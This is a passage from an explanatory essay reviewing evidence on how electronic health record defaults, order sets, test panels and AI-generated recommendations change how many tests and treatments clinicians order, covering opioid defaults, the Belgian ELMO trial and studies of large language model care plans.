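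Results from two emergency departments that replaced a blank quantity field with a default of 10 tablets fit this pattern. *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities* (Delgado and colleagues, 2018) found that prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3% of the total. Most of that increase came from prescriptions for 11 to 20 tablets, which fell by about 20 percentage points. The remaining 2.6 points must have come from prescriptions for more than 20 tablets or fewer than 10, and any shift from fewer than 10 made the prescription larger. According to Raban and colleagues, the average number of tablets didn't change significantly.

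The best evidence on under-treatment comes from the Bronx trial. Across all patients, Bachhuber and colleagues found no significant rise in further opioid prescriptions, emergency visits or hospital stays over the next 30 days. But the default's effect on repeat prescriptions was 4.8 percentage points higher among patients on stronger opioids, such as oxycodone, than among those on weaker ones, and its effect on emergency visits was 1.7 points higher. Over the month, the patients on stronger opioids also received more opioid relative to the other group, roughly the amount in five oxycodone tablets. Some of them may have come back because they were still in pain.

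This was one of several exploratory comparisons, so it could be a chance finding. But the trial had no data on visits to other health systems, so it may have missed some patients who needed more treatment. It also didn't measure pain. Montoy and colleagues didn't measure pain either and, as George notes, didn't track return visits. Medical Xpress' *Opioid prescriptions affected by computer settings* (2020) reports that they considered the risk of harm very low and over-prescribing a far greater danger than under-prescribing. They may well be right, since clinicians could always enter a higher number, but their study couldn't test this.

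Default end times for treatments carry a similar risk. In one study that Raban and colleagues reviewed, a newborn intensive care unit made antibiotic orders stop automatically after 48 hours, and use of injected antibiotics fell by 25%. A doctor who wanted a longer course had to remember to renew the order. Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* describes a Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority analysis in which automatic stops that canceled treatment were one of the main problems with default values, along with wrong doses and wrong times.

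### Leaving the field blank

A hospital that doesn't trust any single default number can remove the default and make prescribers type a number themselves, which is an active choice. *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) studied an emergency department in Wisconsin that removed a default of 20 opioid tablets without announcing it. The share of prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets fell from half to 23%, and the median fell from 20 tablets to 15. The share for more than 20 tablets rose slightly, from 7.1% to 8.8%, so the default may have been keeping some prescriptions smaller.

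Santistevan and colleagues argue that the wider spread could be good, because patients differ in how much pain they have and how long it lasts. They also point out that each doctor may have replaced the hospital's number with a personal one and given it to every patient, which would widen the spread across the department without tailoring prescriptions to patients. The study had no comparison group, and the number of opioid prescriptions per 1,000 patients fell by almost a third over the same period, so doctors' attitudes to opioids may also have been changing.

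The Memphis study has the same weakness. Lord and colleagues compared the four months before and after the hospital removed its default of 20 in March 2018, using 2,468 prescriptions for tablets that combine oxycodone and acetaminophen. The average prescription fell 15%, from 18.16 tablets to 15.35. Senior and trainee emergency doctors and senior surgeons cut their prescriptions by about 5 tablets. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants in emergency medicine cut theirs by about 6. But surgical trainees, and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in surgery, hardly changed theirs.

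Lord and colleagues think these prescribers more likely kept to 20 tablets out of habit formed under the old default than because that number suited the surgical patients, since senior surgeons treated similar patients and did cut back. If so, removing a default may not undo its influence on people who learned to prescribe with it. At Hershey, by contrast, doctors dropped the test as soon as it was no longer pre-ticked, but they'd had only about three months to get used to the default.

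Removing a default doesn't always reduce prescribing. Slovis and colleagues cite a study by Zwank and colleagues in which the average prescription rose from 15.31 to 15.77 tablets after a hospital removed its 15-tablet default. Lord and colleagues suggest that this default was already close to what doctors would have chosen. That fits the results from Memphis and Wisconsin, where prescribers also ended up at around 15 tablets once they had to pick a number themselves.

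An active choice therefore leaves the decision to the doctor, whose habits will influence it. If doctors habitually prescribe too much, a lower default may reduce prescribing more. Johnson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*, report that an emergency department in San Francisco cut its default from 20 tablets to 12, about a three-day supply, and the average prescription fell from 14 tablets to 12. The department announced the change by email and at staff meetings. Earlier researchers had often kept such changes quiet, partly because they worried that clinicians would deliberately override them. This study had no comparison group either, but its results give no sign that a default has to be secret to work.

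The California trial compared a blank field with several defaults. Healio reports that, compared with a default of 20, clinicians prescribed 2.0 fewer tablets with a blank field, 1.2 fewer with a default of 10 and 2.9 fewer with a default of 5. The margins of error overlap, and the default of 20 wasn't part of the randomization, so we can't tell from these figures which option is better. But a blank field may reduce prescribing about as much as a fairly low default, without pushing everyone toward the same number.

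Active choice has had mixed results in getting doctors to start a treatment. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease*, a systematic review, includes a 2023 trial by Adusumalli and colleagues in 28 primary care practices. Doctors who had to choose whether to prescribe a statin, and who also received monthly comparisons with their peers, started statins for 5.5 percentage points more patients than doctors who received neither. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* describes another trial, in which neither active nor passive prompts changed statin prescribing among 82 cardiologists. Even the increase in the first trial is far smaller than those from pre-ticking tests, but the two aren't directly comparable because a patient has to agree to take a statin, possibly for life, while a follow-up blood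 test needs much less discussion.

### When one answer suits almost everyone

A default makes more sense when nearly all patients should get the same thing. Radiation oncologists often take an X-ray or CT scan before every treatment to position the patient precisely. According to guidelines, daily scans are unnecessary for palliative treatment, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than cure. The Hospitalist reports on a trial by Sharma and colleagues (2019), who added a default order for no daily imaging at five University of Pennsylvania practices. The 21 doctors could still select another frequency.

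The trial had a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every practice starts without the change and receives it at a different stage. The university practice went first and the four community practices followed. During the rollout, the researchers could compare practices that had the default with those still waiting for it. The trial covered 1,188 courses of treatment over two years.

The share of patients who had daily scans fell from 68.2% before the default to 32.4% with it. After adjusting for other differences, Sharma and colleagues estimated that the default itself caused a drop of 18.8 percentage points, about half of the raw fall. The adjustment matters because more of the data with the default came from later in the trial, so any general decline in scanning would make the default look more effective than it was. Penn Medicine's own account, *Default Options to Decrease Unnecessary Imaging*,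 gives only the raw figures of 68% and 32%. The adjusted effect is still large, and it represents less waste because these scans were already considered unnecessary under existing guidelines.

Defaults can also increase the use of care that doctors tend to order too late. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 562 patients whom an algorithm had identified from their records as having advanced cancer. For some, the system ordered a consultation with palliative care specialists by default, and doctors could opt out if they gave a reason. In that group, 44% had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care. Having to give a reason may have contributed to the difference.

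Olson and colleagues suggest pre-ticking only those tests that almost every patient needs, because going back for a missed test is more trouble than running an occasional unnecessary one. A rough formula makes the trade-off explicit. Pre-ticking an order is worthwhile when

*s* × *f* × *M* > (1 − *s*) × *r* × *W*

where *s* is the share of patients who need the order, *f* is how often doctors forget it without the tick, *M* is the cost of missing it, *r* is how often doctors leave the tick in place for patients who don't need it, and *W* is the cost of an unnecessary order. The formula assumes that doctors never remove a tick from an order the patient needs, and never add an unnecessary order themselves.

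Suppose that a missed test does five times as much harm as an unnecessary one, that doctors forget 20% of the tests patients need when the box is empty, and that they leave 60% of unnecessary ticks in place when it is pre-ticked. If 90% of patients need the test, the expected harm per patient is 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.9 with an empty box and 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06 with a pre-ticked one, so the hospital should pre-tick it. If only 10% need the test, the expected harm is 0.1 with an empty box and 0.54 with a pre-ticked one, so the hospital should leave it empty.

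The harm from an unnecessary order can vary a lot between patients. For most people an extra platelet count is a minor nuisance, but for a cancer patient at Hershey it could mean another blood draw from a central line, with a risk of infection. Olson and colleagues admit that the hospital hadn't considered this when it pre-ticked the test.

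## Order sets, test panels and the volume of electronic ordering

The pre-ticked platelet count at Hershey was one line in one order set, but replacing a hospital's paper forms with screens changes how doctors order everything. It isn't obvious whether they will order more or less as a result.

Electronic ordering can increase or reduce the number of tests doctors order. Finding a test on a screen can take less effort than filling in a form, and a panel or order set lets a doctor order a dozen tests as easily as one. But a doctor who can see last week's result has less reason to repeat the test, and the software can warn her that an order duplicates an earlier one.

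Seeing patients' past records reduced testing in one experiment. Ben-Assuli, Sagi and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of electronic health records on the ordering of medical tests*, had 26 Israeli doctors each treat two emergency patients played by actors, and decided at random whether the doctor could see the patient's records. Doctors with the records ordered an average of 5.5 tests per case, about 20% fewer than the 6.85 ordered without them. They ordered fewer tests both at the start and after seeing their first results, but only the drop in follow-up tests was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the doctors, such as experience. However, the researchers made sure the records were useful. One patient's file supported a diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome, and the other's contained scans of a widened aorta. Real records often contain nothing so relevant,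 so the effect in an ordinary hospital is probably smaller.

Results from real hospitals are more mixed. In *Implementation of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)*, Collin, Reeves and colleagues (2008) compared an English hospital trust that introduced electronic ordering in 2001–2 with trusts that didn't. The new system filled in forms automatically and offered order sets, but it also displayed earlier results and warned of possible duplicates. Doctors at that trust became slightly less likely to order three common tests at outpatient appointments, while doctors at the other trusts became more likely to order them. The share of appointments with a full blood count fell by 1.9 percentage points at that trust and rose by 4.6 points at the others. Inpatient testing showed no clear change.

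Among patients who came in for a procedure and went home the same day, the odds of having a common kidney and blood-salt test rose almost fourfold at the first trust compared with the other trusts. The increase is so large largely because the first trust started from a low base. The share of these patients who had the test rose 8 points there, from 2.2% to 10.2%, and nearly 9 points at one of the comparison trusts, from 9.9% to 18.7%.

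Only one trust in the study adopted electronic ordering, so the effect of any other change there could be mistaken for an effect of the software. Collin and colleagues also cite a review of 11 studies. Electronic ordering was associated with fewer laboratory tests in seven of them, no change in three and more tests in one. This evidence gives little reason to think that electronic ordering usually increases laboratory testing.

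### The dispute over electronic access to results

McCormick, Bor and colleagues (2012) reported a less reassuring result in *Health Affairs*, based on a 2008 government survey of 28,741 visits to 1,187 office-based American doctors. Doctors who could view imaging results on a computer were 40% to 70% more likely to order an imaging test. AuntMinnie's *Study finds radiology report access may increase exams ordered* gives the raw rates as 18% of visits with electronic access and 12.9% without it. For CT and MRI scans, the rates were 2.2% and 1.1%. Having an electronic health record made no clear difference by itself.

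Farzad Mostashari, the US government's National Coordinator for Health IT, replied sharply in *Recent Study* (2012). Mostashari's agency was distributing $19 billion to encourage doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records. Mostashari argued that the cause could run the other way, because doctors who order many scans, especially those who profit from them, have more reason to buy a system for viewing them. Mostashari also objected that the study left out clinical decision support and counted tests without assessing whether patients needed them.

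In *The Effect Of Physicians' Electronic Access To Tests*, McCormick, Bor and colleagues (2012) answered that they had checked for reverse causation. The pattern also appeared among doctors who probably hadn't chosen their own computer systems, such as employees and those working for health maintenance organizations (insurers that provide care through their own networks). They had adjusted for the doctor's specialty and many aspects of how the practice was owned and paid, and doctors referring patients to their own scanners didn't explain the result. But they agreed that an observational study can't prove causation.

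These checks deal fairly well with the possibility that heavy users of scans buy the software for themselves, but less well with the influence of the organizations that employ doctors. A large hospital group may buy modern computers and also treat sicker patients, so its doctors would order more scans whether or not they could see old ones. McDonald and Tierney (2012) raised this possibility in *The Effect Of Electronic Health Records On Test Ordering*, noting that McCormick and colleagues had found more testing in practices owned by hospitals. The survey was *cross-sectional*, meaning it compared different doctors at one time. To rule out such differences, researchers would need to follow the same doctors before and after they gained access.

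McDonald and Tierney also questioned how the survey counted tests. Practices filled in the forms by hand, and earlier research had found that this captured fewer than 35% of chest X-rays. A practice with computerized results could look up its tests and report more of them. If two practices ordered the same number of X-rays, but one reported 35% of them and the other reported 49%, the second would appear to order 40% more.

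Two later analyses of the same national survey reached different conclusions. *Do physicians with electronic access to prior imaging actually order more tests* (Hoffman and Song, 2012) repeated the original analysis with some changes to the statistical methods and added data from 2007 and 2009. The result depended heavily on the choice of model. *Electronic Health Records and the Frequency of Diagnostic Test Orders* (Hakim, Hathi and colleagues, 2017) used data on 183,519 patients from 2008 to 2012. After adjustment, doctors with electronic systems were 23% more likely to order imaging and 30% more likely to order a full blood count.

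Hakim and colleagues found the largest differences in big organizations, where individual doctors have little say over computers. They took this as evidence against reverse causation, but it doesn't rule out differences between the organizations themselves. More suggestively, doctors with electronic systems ordered more tests even for patients with depression and other mental disorders, who seldom need blood counts or scans. There was no significant difference for infections and blood diseases, where a blood count is nearly essential. This pattern would be expected if electronic systems encourage optional tests. Better reporting should have raised the count for infections too, although a difference there could have been too small to detect.

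McCormick and colleagues were right that computers remained "unproven as a cost control strategy". Mostashari dismissed this, saying health IT was never meant to save money by reducing test orders. But supporters had promised exactly that, and a widely cited RAND study had estimated savings of $6.6 billion a year on outpatient imaging and laboratory tests. Mostashari was right that the survey couldn't show that electronic access caused the extra scans, or that the scans were wasteful. The imaging finding is also weak evidence about the effect of easy ordering, because it concerned doctors who could view results on a screen, whether or not they ordered on one.

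### When someone else prepares the order

Clinics where nurses or assistants prepare orders for the doctor to sign offer a closer test of the effect of easier ordering. In *The Impact of Team‐Based Ordering Workflows on Ambulatory Physician EHR Time*, Apathy, Yan and Holmgren (2025) compared changes over time among 115 American doctors who began to work this way and 3,115 who always entered their own orders. McCormick and colleagues couldn't make that comparison. Doctors who started getting help placed an estimated 0.47 more orders per visit, a rise of 26.8%. Most of the extra orders were for things other than drugs, such as tests and referrals. The increase came abruptly when the help began.

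After the change, staff helped with about 17% of these doctors' orders, or roughly 0.4 per visit. That is close to the whole increase in orders, so the orders staff prepared may have mostly added to the doctors' own rather than replaced them. Apathy and colleagues found no clear time savings for doctors, though they had expected the help to save time and leave the number of orders unchanged.

The extra orders may have been useful tests that these doctors had previously skipped because they were short of time. Before the change, they placed 1.67 orders per visit, well below the national average of 2.56. They also began to see 22.3% more patients per week, a larger rise than help with ordering alone could explain. Some clinics had probably hired more staff, who could have affected the number of orders in other ways. Apathy and colleagues therefore describe their result as an association, not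 a proven effect.

### How one decision becomes many tests

A panel makes ordering easier in a different way, by letting a doctor order tests that she hasn't considered individually. Suppose a doctor orders a panel of eight tests at 30% of visits because she wants two of them. Without the panel, she would order those two just as often but each of the other six at only 2% of visits. The panel therefore adds 6 × (0.30 − 0.02) = 1.68 tests per visit, using the formula given earlier for extra orders, *k*(*a* − *b*). Her single decision to order the panel may have been sensible for the two tests she wanted.

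In *Impact of Laboratory Test Use Strategies in a Turkish Hospital*, Yılmaz, Kahveci and colleagues (2016) examined records from a large hospital in Ankara. Doctors ordered sodium, potassium and chloride together for 98.5% of patients, although chloride matters only in particular conditions. They also ordered two versions of a prostate test, total and free PSA, at the same time for 98% of patients. Free PSA is useful only if total PSA falls within a middle range, so doctors could have waited for the total PSA result before ordering it. Many doctors had built their own panels to save time, and the hospital concluded that panels were the main cause of its excess testing.

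Unneeded tests can also lead to more tests. Laboratories usually set the normal range for a test so that 95% of healthy people fall inside it. If the results are independent, the chance that a healthy person gets at least one abnormal result from *n* tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 5% for one test, 34% for eight and 64% for 20. Results of related tests tend to be correlated, so the real figures are somewhat lower, but a long panel will still produce many false alarms. McDonald and Tierney warn that a minor abnormality on a screen can prompt further investigation, which is one way easier access to results could increase testing.

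Some panels don't show the doctor which tests they contain. *Enhancing the Understanding and Utilization of Hypercoagulable Workup* describes a seven-test "thrombosis panel" for blood clots at an American hospital network. Guidelines advise against several of the tests during an acute clot or treatment with blood thinners. The order set didn't list the tests, and many clinicians learned what they had ordered only when the results came back. In 2023 the network removed two genetic tests from the panel without telling everyone, so a doctor could also believe she had ordered a test when she hadn't.

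### Taking tests out of panels

When a hospital removes a test from a panel but still lets doctors order it separately, orders for the test usually fall steeply. If doctors keep ordering it as often as before, they probably wanted it all along.

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia created a panel of stool tests for diarrhea that included one for enterovirus, although there was little evidence that this test helped to find the cause. It later removed the test from the panel. In *The Power of Suggestion*, L'Etoile, Li and colleagues (2025) compared orders after each change with the number projected from the existing trend. When the hospital created the panel, orders for the enterovirus test jumped to 43 a month, compared with a projected 28. When it removed the test, orders dropped to 17 a month, 72% below the projected 60. Orders for a bacterial stool test, used as a comparison, showed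 no significant change after the removal.

After the enterovirus test was removed from the panel, doctors ordered it less often than before the panel existed. L'Etoile and colleagues suggest that doctors had used the panel as a list of possible causes, and that some stopped thinking of enterovirus once it was no longer listed. This did little harm because the test was rarely useful, but a hospital that dropped a valuable test from a panel might see the same decline in orders.

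*Laboratory Demand Management Strategies* (Mrazek, Haschke-Becher and colleagues, 2021) describes several similar cases. A UK laboratory removed GGT, a liver enzyme, from its liver function panel, and orders for it fell by 82%. Three cardiology wards at the university hospital in Salzburg removed two heart tests from all their panels, though doctors could still order both at any time. Monthly orders for hsTropT, which detects damage to the heart muscle, fell by 66.1%, and orders for NT-proBNP, a sign of heart failure, fell by 75.8%.

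The Salzburg figures overstate the effect of the panels alone, because the wards were also teaching doctors when to use the tests. According to *The clinically effective use of cardiac markers by restructuring laboratory profiles* (2020), the hospital's account of the change, one ward started with education before the tests were removed from the panels, and all three later received guidelines and presentations. A doctor who has just heard that a test is overused may order it less even if it stays in the panel. The Philadelphia result is better evidence that the panel itself matters, because it had a comparison test and two separate changes.

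Doctors who order fewer tests could miss illness. In Salzburg, patients didn't stay longer in hospital or return more often within 30 days, but these are crude measures that could miss a delayed diagnosis. Mrazek and colleagues describe a better check by Whiting and colleagues. Primary care doctors were given new groups of tests for monitoring chronic diseases, which left out routine blood counts and liver tests. Liver testing fell by 22%, but the number of patients found to have a severely raised liver enzyme didn't change significantly. It should have fallen if doctors had stopped testing people with serious liver disease.

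A laboratory can also remove a test from a panel without relying on doctors to remember to order it when it's needed. *Managing laboratory test ordering* describes a Spanish laboratory that dropped the liver enzyme AST from its basic panel but adds it automatically if a related enzyme, ALT, is abnormal. The laboratory also took phosphate out of a rheumatology panel and adds it back if calcium is abnormal. Patients whose first result is normal avoid the extra test, and the others don't need to give another blood sample.

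### Where a test appears on the menu

Even without a panel, doctors order more of what they see first. The Ankara hospital split its ordering screen into two pages and moved overused tests to the second. Over the next year, total orders for those tests fell by 38.5%, even though the hospital saw slightly more patients. Yılmaz and colleagues estimate that the whole program saved $371,183.

The hospital also banned panels, held educational meetings, sent each department a monthly report on its costs and added a reminder about tests ordered in the previous week. It's therefore impossible to say how much of the drop came from moving tests to the second page. Among the tests moved there, orders fell by 85% for one toxoplasmosis test and 67.7% for folic acid, but only 12.6% for C3, a protein that doctors measure in some immune diseases. Doctors presumably kept looking for the tests they had a reason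 to order, and mostly dropped those they had been ordering out of habit.

### Better lists: the ELMO trial

Besides removing tests, a hospital can use the convenience of order sets to promote better choices. Order sets are popular. Naicker (2024), in *Patterns and Perceptions of Standard Order Set Use Among Physicians*, counted 335,066 uses in five Australian hospitals in the first five months of 2021. But the evidence that they improve care is weak. Naicker cites a review of 36 studies, of which 30 reported favorable results but few had strong designs.

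The best evidence on laboratory tests comes from ELMO, a Belgian trial that Delvaux, Piessens and colleagues (2020) report in *Clinical decision support improves the appropriateness of laboratory test ordering*. It included 280 general practitioners in 72 practices, and the researchers randomly assigned each practice to one of two ordering screens. Doctors in both groups ordered electronically and began by entering the reason for testing, such as diabetes, fatigue or a general check-up. The trial covered 17 common reasons.

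Doctors in the comparison group then chose tests as usual. *Electronic Laboratory Medicine ordering with evidence-based Order sets in primary care*, the trial's protocol, describes the usual screen as an overview of common tests, much like the old paper form. Doctors in the other group saw an order set with only the tests that Flemish guidelines recommended for that reason for testing. They could accept the list, delete tests or add others. The researchers paid doctors for enrolling patients but not for using the order sets.

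Over seven months, the doctors ordered 280,804 tests for 9,683 patients. Delvaux and colleagues scored each patient's tests as

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of appropriate tests, *b* is the number of inappropriate ones and *c* is the number of recommended tests that the doctor failed to order. A doctor therefore couldn't get a perfect score just by ordering less. The score counted missing tests for only four conditions, however, so it was much better at detecting too many tests than too few.

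| | With order sets | Without order sets |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate share of tests | 58% | 38% |
| Tests per order | 24 | 31 |
| Patients with a possible diagnostic error | 2.4% | 3.0% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that doctors with order sets ordered roughly 14 appropriate tests and 10 inappropriate ones each time, while those without ordered roughly 12 and 19. Most of the improvement came from leaving out tests the patient didn't need. Even with a recommended list, doctors still added many tests of their own.

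To look for harm, clinicians who didn't know which group a patient belonged to reviewed 8,169 new diagnoses for signs of delay. The difference between the groups could have been due to chance. The confidence interval ran from 1.4 percentage points fewer errors with order sets to 0.05 points more, which is below the 1-point increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept. This is good evidence that doctors could safely order fewer tests, at least over seven months, although the reviewers could not find illnesses that were still undiagnosed.

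The improvement in appropriateness is less certain than it looks. Delvaux and colleagues judged the tests by the same guidelines they had used to write the order sets, so the score partly measures how closely doctors followed the list. The score also depended on the reasons doctors entered for their orders. Doctors with order sets gave type 2 diabetes as a reason for 39% of their orders, compared with 20% in the other group. This may be partly because their patients were four years older on average, but the order sets may also have encouraged doctors to record reasons more carefully, which would make more of their tests count as appropriate. When the researchers left out general check-ups, where they thought this problem was most likely, the gain shrank from 21 percentage points to 13.

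The fall in the number of tests doesn't depend on how anyone classified them. The age difference probably doesn't explain it, since older patients with more chronic illness would usually need more tests.

The Belgian order sets and the Philadelphia panel both gave doctors a convenient list of tests, but testing fell with the Belgian lists and rose with the Philadelphia one. The Belgian lists were short, specific to the patient's problem and based on guidelines. For a general check-up, for example, the order set contained very few tests, because there is no evidence that such check-ups reduce illness or death. *Using pathology-specific laboratory profiles in Clinical Pathology to reduce inappropriate test requesting* reports that testing also fell, by about 5%, in an Italian district that introduced test lists for specific conditions and trained its doctors, while it rose by about 1% in a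 comparison district.

Even a well-designed order set does little when the patient shouldn't be tested at the doctor's office at all. For a suspected blood clot in the lung, the Belgian order set advised doctors to send the patient to emergency care instead. Among the orders doctors placed anyway, only 6% of the tests were appropriate with the order set and 2% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

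## Orders and treatments suggested by AI

An order set is the same for every patient with a given condition, but AI can write a new list of orders for each patient without a committee having to agree on its length. The effect on the number of orders depends on how much care the AI suggests and how much of it clinicians accept. Most studies measure only one of these, so their results are easy to overinterpret.

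### How much care AI proposes

AI models usually propose more care than doctors do when researchers ask them for a complete plan. In *Comparative cost of care recommended by large language models versus treating physicians*, Aran and colleagues (2026) gave 20 general-purpose models 200 anonymized notes from outpatient and emergency visits, then priced each model's plans and the doctors' plans at Medicare rates. TechTarget reports that the AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit and the doctors' plans $97. Averages for individual models ranged from $209, more than twice the doctors' average, to $599.

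Tests account for $105 of the $217 difference. According to Hi-News.ru's *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи. В чём подвох?*, an article on a Russian popular science site, specialist referrals account for almost all the rest. The models also recommended more drugs, but the researchers didn't include drug prices, so the full difference would be larger.

The extra tests were concentrated in the roughly two-thirds of visits where the doctor had ordered none. Depending on the model, the AI added tests at 45% to 79% of these visits. The most common additions included a full blood count, a metabolic panel, and tests of thyroid function, cholesterol and long-term blood sugar. These are general screening tests, and it's easy to think of a reason to order them for almost any adult.

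Some of the gap comes from comparing two different kinds of document. A doctor's note may leave out routine orders, and a doctor who plans to see the patient again can wait before testing. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* that doctors spread tests over several visits and ration those that rarely help, while an AI model can list every textbook test in one answer without penalty. Some of the extra care was also useful, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans in Aran's study included something the doctor had missed. We still can't tell how much of the extra $217 was well spent, because the same plan could contain one overlooked test and several pointless ones.

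If doctors accepted just 10% of this extra care by value, each visit would cost $21.70 (22%) more. Like the formula for extra orders, this estimate assumes that accepted suggestions don't replace other orders.

AI seems to suggest much less unnecessary care when researchers ask about one questionable test at a time. UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses* describes an experiment on six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers took 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against low-value care. For each, they wrote ten cases in which the patient didn't need the test or treatment and five in which the patient did.

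The models recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of responses and wrongly advised against necessary care in only 0.6%. For eight of the 15 recommendations, they never suggested unnecessary care. They did worst on ultrasound scans of small thyroid nodules, which they wrongly recommended in 42.8% of responses, and on electrocardiograms for low-risk patients, at 28.3%. American medical societies disagree about when to scan such nodules. The models also differed from each other. In The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, one researcher warns that chatbots could conflict sharply on identical cases, with rates of unnecessary testing from below 10% to 80%.

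These results are compatible with Aran's. An AI model writing an open-ended plan can choose from hundreds of tests. If there are 20 plausible tests that a patient doesn't need, and the AI recommends each of them 5.4% of the time, it would still add about one unnecessary test per patient. The Choosing Wisely recommendations are also well publicized, so the models have probably learned them better than the unwritten habits doctors use to decide that a tired patient can go home without a blood test.

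Designers can also limit how often the AI makes suggestions. Zeltzer and colleagues compared AI recommendations with doctors' decisions at 461 virtual urgent care visits run by Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The AI gave no recommendation in about 20% of cases because it wasn't confident enough. The Jerusalem Post's *AI may be better than physicians at making clinical decision* reports that four experienced doctors rated 77% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of the treating doctors' decisions, and that the AI avoided unnecessary antibiotics. The visits were for common complaints such as coughs and urinary symptoms, where guidelines are fairly clear. The researchers didn't record whether the treating doctors had looked at the AI's recommendations, so the study doesn't show whether the recommendations influenced their decisions.

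### How many suggestions clinicians accept

Before large language models, researchers at Stanford built an order recommender that worked like an online shop's list of related products. They searched the records of more than 74,000 hospital patients for orders that doctors tended to place together. When a doctor began entering orders for a new patient, the software listed other orders that usually went with them and updated the list after each entry.

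In *Physician Usage and Acceptance of a Machine Learning Recommender System*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) gave 34 doctors five simulated emergencies and randomly varied whether the recommender was available. Doctors placed an average of 17.1 orders per case with it and 15.8 without it, and took about the same time either way.

The increase is small compared with how much the doctors used the recommender. About 59% of their orders, or roughly 10 of the 17.1, came from its lists. If only 1.3 of those were additional, the doctors would have searched for and placed nearly nine of the ten anyway. The recommender therefore mostly saved them from searching, and its high uptake overstates its influence on what they ordered. They ordered about a quarter of the items suggested, so the lists must have contained around 40 items per case. In the earlier formula, *k* is about 40, *a* is 25% and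 *b* is roughly 22%.

This makes sense because the recommender had learned from the hospital's own doctors, so it mostly suggested what another doctor there would have ordered. The language models in Aran's study, by contrast, proposed a lot of care that doctors hadn't chosen. If doctors accepted a quarter of those suggestions, nearly all of the accepted orders would be additional.

In *OrderRex clinical user testing*, Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020) tested the same recommender on 43 doctors and also checked the quality of their orders. Each doctor had the recommender for three of five cases, chosen at random, and could always use the ordinary search box and order sets. Four doctors scored every order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate).

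The median number of orders rose from 15 to 16. Neither the average score per order nor the number of orders with a score of zero or below clearly changed, so the extra orders were probably about as appropriate as the others. Doctors made about 10% fewer clicks. They used at least one suggestion in 127 of the 129 cases where the recommender was available, although this was optional.

The two papers probably don't give independent results, so it's safer to count them as one finding than as a finding and its replication. Both come from largely the same Stanford team and use the same recommender and the same five simulated cases. Chiang and colleagues published theirs in May 2020, five months after the larger study finished recruiting its 43 doctors, so many or all of their 34 doctors may be among those 43.

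The result is also hard to apply to an ordinary clinic because the cases included bacterial meningitis, a blood clot in the lung and severe internal bleeding. Patients with these conditions need many orders quickly, and an extra one is often useful. A patient with a mild cough may need no tests, so a list of likely orders could do more harm.

*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports on the use of MedGuard in real prescribing. MedGuard uses machine learning to flag prescriptions that don't fit the patient's recorded diagnoses. It raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and clinicians accepted 56.55% of the alerts. A similar system, MedAware, raised alerts on only 0.4% of prescriptions in a hospital ward, and clinicians accepted 43% of the alerts. With older systems based on fixed rules, clinicians override between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

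Rare and well-chosen suggestions may therefore get more attention, though the figures come from different hospitals and kinds of alert. Accepting a MedGuard alert also didn't always change the prescription. Sometimes the clinician only added a missing diagnosis to the record.

### Better scores from longer plans

Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tested how AI suggestions change doctors' plans. They created written patient cases from *BMJ Best Practice*, a medical reference work, and divided 200 of them among nine primary care doctors. For each case, the doctor first wrote a plan for diagnosis, tests and treatment, and could consult ordinary reference works but not AI. The doctor then saw an AI recommendation and could revise the plan.

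Another AI model compared the plans with the reference work and graded them on a four-point scale. The share of plans given the top grade, which the researchers call adherence, rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after doctors saw the AI's recommendation. Grades improved in 51 cases and fell in six. The doctors changed 84% of their plans in some way.

Doctors mostly added orders and treatments. In 30% of cases, they added or refined an order for imaging or another special study. They also added blood tests, drugs, counseling and referrals. They removed some low-yield tests, but Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute the better grades mainly to the additions. Harmful changes were uncommon. Doctors added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of cases and dropped a necessary test in 3.5%.

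The low rate of inappropriate additions is reassuring only if the grader could recognize an unnecessary test. The grader mainly checked whether a plan contained what the reference work recommended. A missing item could lower the plan's score by one or more grades, while an extra test usually mattered less. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scoring may reward exhaustive checklists.

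The same additional orders can count as an improvement in one study and as over-ordering in another, depending on how each study scores them. Suppose a patient needs three tests. One doctor orders two of them and nothing else, and another orders all three plus six that the patient doesn't need. The second doctor would probably get the better grade in the Google study. Under the Belgian ELMO trial's formula, *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*), the first doctor scores 2/3, or 67%, and the second scores 3/9, or 33%.

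The starting figure of 50.5% also makes the doctors look worse than they probably are. More than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist care outside their usual work. Doctors also tend to write short notes that leave out routine steps, so some of the improvement could come from more thorough writing. Only 2.0% of the doctors' original plans contained a major error, such as an unsafe dose or a missed emergency.

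Some of the improvement in the Google study could also come from taking a second look, because no group of doctors revised their plans without AI. In a randomized trial summarized by NEJM Clinician, 92 doctors worked through five complex cases with or without GPT-4, and those who had it performed significantly better. That result makes it less likely that extra time explains the Google study's whole improvement, but it provides little evidence about whether the additional tests were worthwhile.

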